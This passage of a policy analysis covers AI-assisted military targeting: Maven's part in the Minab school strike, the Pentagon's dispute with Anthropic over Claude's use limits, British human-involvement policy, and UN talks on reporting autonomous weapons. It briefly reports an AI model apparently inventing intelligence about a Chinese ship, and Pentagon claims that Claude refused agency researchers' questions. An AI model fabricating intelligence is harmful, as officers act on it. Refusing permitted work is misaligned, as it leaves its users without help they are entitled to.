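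Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is odd, because images from 2019 should have shown what was visible in 2018. The images may have been older than reported, or too low in resolution to show a playground.

Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Nobody from the civilian harm team reviewed it. The officials blamed this partly on the cuts and partly on a separate decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. They did not claim that a review would certainly have saved the school.

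According to Report, CNN has reported that commanders went ahead after ignoring a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If this is right, somebody caught the problem in time, and the failure lay partly with whoever dismissed the warning. It is unclear from the public accounts who gave the warning, who received it or whether it concerned this school in particular.

#### Whether AI contributed

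The Pentagon has published no finding that AI caused the error. The officials who described its unreleased investigation listed over-reliance on AI as one of several failures, along with old intelligence, hurried planning and the staff cuts. The over-reliance they described was that some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why those people expected this.

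People had labelled the site a military facility years earlier, and Maven seems to have passed the label on. That is different from an image detector mistaking a school for a barracks, which none of these officials described. Staff apparently trusted the program to perform a check that its maker says was not its function, whereas in the usual kind of automation bias, someone accepts a program's wrong answer.

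Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated Maven had failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government kept primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contract doesn't describe. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to *Palantalk*, Paro and Yirak's newsletter about their podcast.

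After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that Maven did not do this check properly, or at all, in February, though the older version may still have worked as designed.

Without Maven, staff would have used the same database and might have made the same mistake. But they would also have spent longer on the list, and someone might have looked up a recent picture of the site. Public information isn't enough to tell which would have happened. An investigator with Maven's records might be able to tell, if they show who opened the Minab file, what the program displayed and how long that person looked at it.

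#### What the government has acknowledged

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school in Minab. The administration at first tried to blame Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. The public learned the military's own view from a leak. On 11 March, 11 days after the strike, the New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces hit the school by mistake.

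The full investigation began that month. By September it had been nearly complete for several months, according to officials involved. CNN had reported in the summer that the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigation was still unreleased in late November, almost nine months after the strike.

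The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at the school and in a second strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission concluded that American forces had not taken all the practical steps open to them to check what the building was, and it judged this to be worse than negligence. Its report is not binding. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Her reply, as Zee News quotes it, did not address how the school became a target.

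### What Congress asked

More than 120 House Democrats, led by Sara Jacobs of California, wrote to Hegseth on 12 March. Several of their questions were specific enough for a short factual answer.

| Question | What has come out |
|---|---|
| What role did AI play in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations? | Cooper confirmed that AI sifts data. Anonymous officials described how Maven shortened list preparation. Nothing is public about legal determinations. |
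| Did people review the AI's work, and at what point? | Officials say that people make the decisions. They have not identified the stage, the number of reviewers or the time each had. |
| Did Maven identify the school as a target? | Anonymous officials say the site went into Maven already labelled as military and came out as a recommended target. No official has confirmed this on the record. |
| Did a person verify the target? | No official answer. The UN mission found that verification fell short. |

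Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July. On 16 September, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on the wider subject, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio reported that witnesses at the hearing doubted that human approval guarantees control. The commission can hold hearings but has no power over legislation, so it had little leverage to get answers from the Pentagon.

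Within days of the hearing, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The three senators are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee, respectively. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they wanted inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access when investigating two incidents and to make more of their findings public.

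One incident was Minab, for which the senators cited reports of "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data". That wording gives the software a more central role than Bloomberg's sources did, and the senators offered no evidence beyond the public reports. The other was an aborted operation to intercept a ship. Special Operations Command Pacific had circulated intelligence that may have contained a claim an AI model made up. Report, relaying CNN, says the claim was that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The false information at Minab was already in the database, but in this case AI generated it, if the reports are right.

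The senators also asked for access to information about any similar incidents that were not yet public. That request could matter more than the two named cases, because outsiders cannot ask about errors they don't know about. An inspector general could also compare what the software recommended with what officers approved, which reporters cannot do. Neither Hegseth nor Clayton is known to have replied publicly.

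In November, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was "no reason to believe that targeting had AI involvement at all" in the Iran war, but that she needed to know this "for a fact", according to ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*. Taken literally, her remark is hard to reconcile with Cooper's video and Kurilla's speech, but she had just been talking about the girls' school and may have meant that strike alone. Even so, a senator who had followed the case was still unsure whether AI was involved about eight months after the House Democrats first asked. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on 2 November, was still proposing questions for members to put to Pentagon officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

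### What the Anthropic dispute made public

While officials were assuring Congress that people made the decisions, a contract dispute showed which future uses of AI the Pentagon wanted to keep available. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the federal appeals court opinion that outlines the dispute.

In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began.

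On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The military meanwhile used Claude in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The order's 180-day limit allowed for this, but it is awkward to rely on a product in a war while calling it a significant risk.

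The two phrases differ most over autonomous weapons. American law does not ban them, and Directive 3000.09 permits them under conditions that a deputy secretary can rewrite. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore lets the Pentagon put a supplier's model into such a weapon, subject to its own policy. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, for instance in the update that NSPM-11 ordered, the contract would allow the new uses without an amendment. Anthropic's prohibition would still have applied after such a change.

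None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to let Claude select and attack targets. Customers often want broad terms so that they don't have to ask permission later. Hegseth could insist on keeping the option and still tell the Senate truthfully that AI was not making lethal decisions at the time. But the demand is better evidence than his testimony of what the department thought it might want, because he testified in the present tense.

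Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has described the disputed limits much more broadly. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If the terms did bar battlefield management, flagging targets in the Iran war would probably have broken them. The court described only the two narrower prohibitions. Michael may have been paraphrasing loosely or describing other parts of the terms of service, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the whole contract.

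In the same interview, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Officers had apparently stopped using it for targeting sometime after the fighting began. Michael did not give a date or name a replacement in the remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes. Replacing one language model with another could change which sites Maven flags for officers at least as much as retraining a detector would. None of the three laws on autonomous weapons requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about such a replacement.

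Hegseth's January instruction applied to AI contracts in general, so other suppliers faced the same demand. A company that accepted the phrase without further limits would have no contractual ground to object to a lawful use, including use in an autonomous weapon. Palantir's terms make the government primarily responsible for the quality of the data, people familiar with them told Bloomberg. That provision determines who is responsible for an outdated file but does not restrict how officers use the program.

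#### The two sides' reasons and the litigation

The Pentagon argued that a model with built-in limits could fail troops at a dangerous moment. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. A refusal could be deadly only if officers depended on the model for urgent work, so the argument implies that the Pentagon saw a larger role for it than the official statements about sifting data suggest.

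Anthropic replied that the law required evidence of malice, that nobody had found any, and that Hegseth had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

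Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, thought the fight was mainly about how fast the military should adopt the technology. He told Lyngaas that his biggest concerns about autonomous systems were whether commanders could predict and control them. A supplier's ban is a crude way to address those concerns because it rules out well-tested weapons along with bad ones. It also lets a private company decide what the armed forces may do with a lawful tool, which was the Pentagon's main complaint.

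Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation made under a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary. The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. The judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

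Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A rehearing would be about the meaning of a procurement law, so the judges would have little reason to ask what officers used Claude for in Iran.

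## British policy on AI targeting and secret rules of engagement

In June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence published a policy on military AI called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy allows AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". During operations, British troops also follow rules of engagement, which the ministry keeps secret, so outsiders cannot see what this requirement means for a crew in a particular operation.

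### The 2022 policy and the rules for applying it

The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) explains that how much human control is "context-appropriate" depends on the system's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and other factors. Fighting at sea or defending against fast aircraft might justify more autonomy than fighting in a complex urban area.

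The UK Government counts it as human involvement when authorised and qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit a system's behaviour at any point in its life, not only at the moment of attack. Its examples include testing before use, "setting system parameters" during use and investigations afterwards. An officer who sends an armed drone to attack missile boats in one stretch of sea for two hours would count as involved, even if nobody sees the boat that the drone picks. American policy is much the same.

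On this reading, an operator who lowers the operating threshold of software that recommends targets is exercising human control as the ministry describes it, because the threshold is a system parameter. This is true even if the officers who approve attacks then receive many more wrong targets.

Ministers have repeated the same wording when asked for a firmer commitment. In about 2023, Forces News reported, an MP asked James Cartlidge, a defence minister, to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. He replied that there must be context-appropriate human involvement. This does not answer the question, because involvement can fall well short of direct control. The government has been more definite about nuclear weapons, promising to keep them under human political control "at all times".

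The UK Ministry of Defence set out its rules for applying the policy in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The government had promised it for early 2024 and published the first part, a directive to staff, that November. One of its aims, according to the cover note, is to assure Parliament and the public. The directive covers digital systems as well as robotic ones, according to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, an outline by the law firm Burges Salmon. The directive should therefore apply to a program that only recommends targets, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

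The entry for *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the directive's subjects as ethics governance, requirements over a system's life, quality, safety, security and assurance, but does not list notifying Parliament. Each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ethical principles, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Those officers published a progress report in 2025.

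The second part of JSP 936 is a toolkit for assessing ethical risks. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a project run with the ministry's research laboratory, lists it as unavailable to the public. Outsiders can therefore read the directive but not the method staff use to assess a system's risks. Practice may also differ from the directive. Nineteen months after the directive appeared, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) was still examining practical difficulties in carrying it out.

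### What the Lords asked for

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence to it. The committee published its report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The committee wanted Parliament to have a greater role in decisions on autonomous weapons (UK Parliament, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*). The government replied on 21 February 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Building a smarter smartbomb*, 2024).

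| The committee's request | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Give Parliament the time and information to scrutinise AI policy | Agreed in general; for classified programmes, "suitable information" through "appropriate mechanisms" |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews of weapons work, and set thresholds for a new review | A new review "would be appropriate" after material changes; no thresholds given |
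| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Too hard to separate from the cost of wider programmes, though the ministry was looking for a solution |
| Publish the ethics advisory panel's membership and minutes | Agreed |

The committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon was close to the Pentagon's, but limited to lethal force. The government refused to adopt it, arguing that campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning the weapons it covers. It also argued that a definition based on what a system can do would cover systems whose operators never let them use that capability.

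The second objection has some merit. A Patriot battery whose crew approves every shot would still count as fully autonomous because it has a switch for automatic mode. But the committee asked for a definition, not a ban, and the Pentagon has had a published definition since 2012 and still permits autonomous weapons.

The government's statement that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons is hard to test without an agreed definition. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the government said it meant weapons that "operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". The drone sent after missile boats is fully autonomous under the committee's definition, but not under the government's, provided the ministry considers the officer's choice of area and time appropriate and somebody answers for the result. The ministry could field many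 such drones without making the statement to the United Nations untrue.

The committee warned that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". The UK Government pointed to the evidence and closed briefings it had given the inquiry, and promised to keep engaging with Parliament. It did not specify who decides what information is suitable to share, or whether the ministry would offer it or wait to be asked. The chairman, Lord Lisvane, opened a Lords debate on the report on 19 April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee now lists no current inquiries, so others in Parliament would have to follow up on the promise.

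Some information has since become public, including the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The minutes record that officials wanted the panel's advice at that meeting on putting JSP 936 into practice, not its comments on the directive's text. Parliament has also received spending figures. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), the long-delayed Defence Investment Plan of 2026 includes more than £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web". These are multi-year plans, but the committee had asked for annual figures.

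### Why the rules of engagement stay secret

The government's 2024 reply mentions rules of engagement once, among the means by which the armed forces hold people to account, but gives no reason for withholding them. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 provides the legal grounds for refusing a request. Section 26 exempts information if its release would be likely to harm the capability, effectiveness or security of British forces or forces working with them. For example, an enemy who knew when a crew was forbidden to fire could try to stay within those conditions.

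The exemption is not absolute, so the ministry must weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. The ministry may also refuse to confirm that it holds the information if confirming this would do harm. The British test depends on the likely harm from disclosure, so a document marked secret is not automatically exempt. In principle, the ministry could have to release a rule from a finished operation while withholding a current one.

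MPs' claim to public disclosure is not much stronger than a journalist's. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should refuse information to Parliament only when disclosure would be against the public interest, which they judge partly under the Freedom of Information Act. A minister who could lawfully refuse a journalist's request can usually refuse an MP's question too. Ministers can tell a committee more in a closed meeting, but its members cannot then repeat what they hear.

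Ministers have occasionally discussed a weakness in rules of engagement, as Ivor Caplin did after the loss of a Tornado over Kuwait. But those were the rules of the American Patriot crew, and Parliament heard about them because an inquiry had investigated the deaths of two British airmen.

### The proposal to make human involvement optional

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that defence ministers were "re-examining" the principle that people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. The article described a debate inside the government but reported no draft policy, decision or date for a decision.

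The article quoted only one minister, Al Carns, who was responsible for the armed forces. Carns said he always insisted on a human in the loop, but that it must be possible "to take the human out of the loop" if necessary, because adversaries would not care about having one. He added that this was consistent with government policy and that Britain would stick to its strict rules. The article included no separate statement from the ministry. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) later quoted only his remark about adversaries, which made him sound more eager to drop the safeguard than he had been.

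Carns was probably right about the policy. It requires human involvement but does not require a person to choose each target, so an officer could take the human out of the loop for a particular attack and still comply. Carns said some British weapons already had a good deal of autonomy, "where missile systems can fly forward and identify targets and strike them". The officials who wanted to make human involvement optional went further than the policy allows, because it says there "must" be some. Their proposal would need a new policy and would conflict with Britain's statement to the United Nations that no state should develop or deploy weapons without human involvement.

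Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions could put heavy pressure on the law on responsibility and civilian protection. Experts also told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans doing so. The government had already begun a review in February of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems, and might use it to change the policy.

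The government is not known to have adopted the proposal since. On 10 June the head of the armed forces announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force. His speech, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), mentions "enabling autonomous systems to decide and act in complex environments" as something AI could do for defence, but he chose to talk about other subjects. Over the summer Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and the defence secretary changed twice, with Wes Streeting now in the post, so any answer to the May report would have to come from a different government.

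Burnham's government has announced two agreements on military AI, which Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. A deal of 24 August lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a partnership with the United States was announced on 22 September. The Ukrainian deal could change what British software treats as a target, because a detector learns what counts as a target from its training examples. Parliament can learn from the announcement that such training will happen, but not what any retrained system will do differently. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the armed forces put AI into use.

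### What Parliament could learn about a change in an operation

The British Army is building a targeting network called Asgard, which uses AI to identify and prioritise targets and suggest weapons. General Roly Walker, the head of the army, said Asgard had cut the targeting process from hours or days to "seconds or minutes", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*. A person currently has to be in the loop, but officials suggested that this could change, and the i Paper reported that the system could technically run without human oversight. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reported that the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies in January 2026 to develop decision-support software under the programme.

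Suppose British forces use a network like this in a war, and their commanders make three changes. First, they let majors approve attacks that previously needed a colonel's approval. This change would be in the commanders' orders, which a minister could refuse to discuss. The 2022 policy concerns AI and does not assign powers to ranks, so it would not reveal the change.

If an operator lowered the software's operating threshold, JSP 936 might lead staff to record and assess the change. Ministry of Defence lawyers might also review the software again if they considered the change material. Their reviews cover weapons and any other "means or method of warfare", and it is debatable whether a program that only recommends targets counts as either. Parliament would not learn of the change through either step.

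Finally, a commander lets the system attack vehicles in one valley for two hours without anyone approving each target. This gives the system far more authority than the first two changes, but the published policy could stay the same if the ministry judged the limits on place and time to be appropriate. If the software could already work this way, engineers would not have to update it, so there might be no material change to trigger a new legal review.

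After all three changes, a minister could truthfully tell the House of Commons that policy had not changed and that people remained involved. Congress would not necessarily hear of such changes, but American law requires a briefing when the autonomous weapons directive changes and a notice when officials waive the directive's rules. No British statute gives Parliament an equivalent right. If the ministry rewrote the 2022 policy to make human involvement optional, it would probably publish the new version, as it did the old one. But it could also leave the text unchanged and decide that less human involvement was appropriate.

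MPs would learn more by asking whether British forces attack any targets that no person has individually approved. A minister could answer yes or no without describing the operation, but might still refuse. A committee could ask for details in private, citing the government's 2024 promise of suitable information. But the government gave classified programmes as its example, and it is unclear whether the promise also covers a commander's wartime orders.

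## International commitments on reporting military AI

Foreign governments have little more right than Parliament to be told when British commanders let software choose targets. Many states have accepted international commitments on military AI since 2023, and a 1977 treaty already required its parties to check whether new weapons were lawful. Most of these commitments concern how a state manages its own systems. The few that call for sharing information with outsiders largely let the state decide what to share.

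### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Britain, France, Russia and China are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. The Pentagon still requires legal reviews under its own rules.

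The article does not require a state to publish the conclusion of a review, or even to reveal that it has done one. Under Article 84, parties must send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol. This requirement might cover a regulation that sets up a review procedure, but it is very unlikely to cover a lawyer's opinion on a particular missile.

Article 36 also doesn't settle whether retraining a weapon's software makes the weapon "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, advised in a 2006 guide that states should review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed. This makes sense for retraining, because the lawyers' conclusion depends on test results. For example, they might approve an armed drone that uses the launcher detector partly because tests show it seldom attacks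 civilian lorries. If a retrained version attacks more of them, those results no longer apply.

Lawyers do not have to start a new review for every software update, which a government could fairly call impractical because engineers update software constantly. Some updates, such as a correction to the operator's display, do not affect which vehicles the drone attacks. A retrained detector might, so engineers would have to test it before anyone decided whether a legal review was necessary. The lawyers could set limits in advance, such as a maximum rate of attacks on civilian vehicles, and review the weapon again if a new version exceeds them. Lowering the operating threshold could also cause the weapon to exceed these limits, even without retraining.

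However carefully a state did all this, other states would learn nothing from it unless it chose to tell them.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and opened a revised text for endorsement that November. The declaration is not legally binding. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but China, Russia and India had not.

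The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it applies to programs like Maven that fall outside the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Endorsing states agree to release appropriate information about how they carry out its measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. To meet this commitment, Britain could cite JSP 936 and the United States could cite Directive 3000.09, though neither document identifies which commander may let a system attack without further approval.

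Another measure explicitly concerns transparency, but only to a state's own defence personnel. They should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources and documentation used to develop its military AI. A Pentagon auditor should therefore be able to find out which images were used to train the launcher detector, but the measure does not entitle an allied government to that information.

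The declaration also says that states should check, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not deteriorated in systems that keep learning or receive continuous updates. Such checks would catch an update that disabled the drone's ability to stop on command. They might not catch one that made the drone more likely to attack lorries, unless the state counted accuracy as a safety feature.

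### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. Each of the first three produced a voluntary declaration.

| Summit | What it asks states to share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Good practices and lessons learned | Accepted | Accepted |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Good practices and lessons learned, alongside measures to build confidence between states | Accepted | Did not accept |
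| A Coruña, February 2026 | Information on national oversight arrangements, where national security allows | Did not accept | Did not accept |

Britain and France accepted all three declarations, and Russia accepted none. Support fell at A Coruña, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed, compared with about 60 for each of the earlier declarations.

The request at A Coruña was the most specific, since states can describe their oversight arrangements in a way that others can compare. The great powers may have left because the declarations had begun to ask something of them, but other reasons are at least as likely, since the request was optional and the American government had changed since Seoul. A state could comply fully by describing who supervises its military AI, without disclosing who may approve an attack.

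### The UN expert group's text

The most detailed text comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), required the group to adopt its report by consensus.

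The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has two provisions on sharing or reporting information. The first encourages the "voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States" on legal reviews, "bearing in mind" national security and commercial secrets. A state could satisfy it by explaining how its lawyers conduct a review, without mentioning any weapon. Under the second, states "must" have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war, but the reports stay inside the state.

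The draft is stronger on changes to a weapon. It says states should review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the weapon's expected effects. This answers the question that Article 36 leaves open, at least for weapons. A drone that attacks more lorries after retraining would need a review. On a natural reading, so would a drone with a lower operating threshold. The draft also says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning as it operates.

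Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes an online consultation in January at which some participants were concerned that the draft still did not deal sufficiently with AI systems that change continuously. A review triggered by "a modification" works best when engineers release a new version every few months. If a model changes a little every night, no single change may be significant, though a year's worth could be. Comparing each version with the one the lawyers last approved, instead of with the previous night's, would solve most of this problem.

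The text covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It therefore does not cover Lavender or Maven, and neither does the American directive.

#### What changed before the group adopted it

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. On 3 September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a shorter version of the text. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with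 manufacturing, among other things.

The chair also used "material" throughout to describe important changes, because he thought words like "substantially" were too ambiguous. This helps little, because an engineer who lowers a threshold can deny that the change is material as easily as deny that it is substantial, which is the test in the Pentagon's directive. A numerical limit on wrong targets would be harder to dispute. The chair cut another paragraph to its essentials so that it would not interfere "in internal matters". That description would fit the paragraph on investigating incidents, though the transcript does not identify the subject of the shortened paragraph.

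According to a United Nations transcript, on the last day, before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that each "must" in the text reflected duties a state already had, that each state would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations, and that nobody had to share source code or training data. On this reading, the text creates no new reporting duty.

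The chair recorded his own understanding that a system counts as autonomous if it can attack without intervention, regardless of its intended main function. The British government had objected to definitions based on capability in 2024, but this time it joined the consensus and welcomed the result. Joining the consensus may not mean that Britain changed its national policy, since the chair called the wording a working characterisation.

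If states had to list their autonomous weapons under a definition of this kind, the American list would presumably include the Patriot because it has an automatic mode. The list would not show whether crews may switch that mode on, so the entry would stay the same if a commander gave or withdrew permission.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. The final text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Outsiders could still follow most of the drafting because UNODA posts successive drafts and working papers on the meeting's web page, and the diplomats have been much more open than the armed forces that own the weapons.

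### The November review conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, was responsible for the next decision. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria had argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own "forms and methods" of human control (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

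Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of the three could have blocked the proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

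Early on Saturday 21 November, the expert group received a mandate to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports her disappointment that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention. That failure is a bad sign for any new reporting duty, which would depend on similar meetings to examine the reports.

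Support had been much wider in the General Assembly. In October its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, gives the same number. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single country can block such a resolution, but the resolution does not bind any state.

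Over the next two years, supporters of reporting could try to make the draft's voluntary exchange mandatory. They would need agreement from Russia, which wants control left to each state, and Türkiye, which insists that nothing should lead to a binding instrument. A clause that both accepted would probably require little.

### What states could tell each other

The same convention already has stricter reporting rules for mines, which also attack without anyone approving the target. Its amended protocol on mines requires parties to submit annual reports on subjects such as legislation and mine clearance. They must also record where they lay mines and, once fighting ends, give the other side the records for areas they no longer control. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties. They accepted a duty to inform a former enemy because mines go on killing after a war, whereas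 a drone's permission to attack ends with its mission. The protocol is therefore a better precedent for annual reports on military AI than for handing over operational records.

An annual report on delegated authority could use limits that the expert group's draft already lists: types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. A state might report that it allows uncrewed boats to attack warships without approval for each attack, for up to two hours at a time, and that an officer of a stated rank must authorise each mission. If the state later extended this permission to land vehicles, its next report would have to include the change, which an exchange of "practices" on legal reviews would not reveal.

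States would need common terms to report changes to targeting authority. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Brazilian working paper that proposes a standard from IEEE, an engineers' association, as a building block for confidence-building measures. A technical standard could stop one government from calling a weapon "supervised" when another would call it autonomous, but it could not oblige either government to report.

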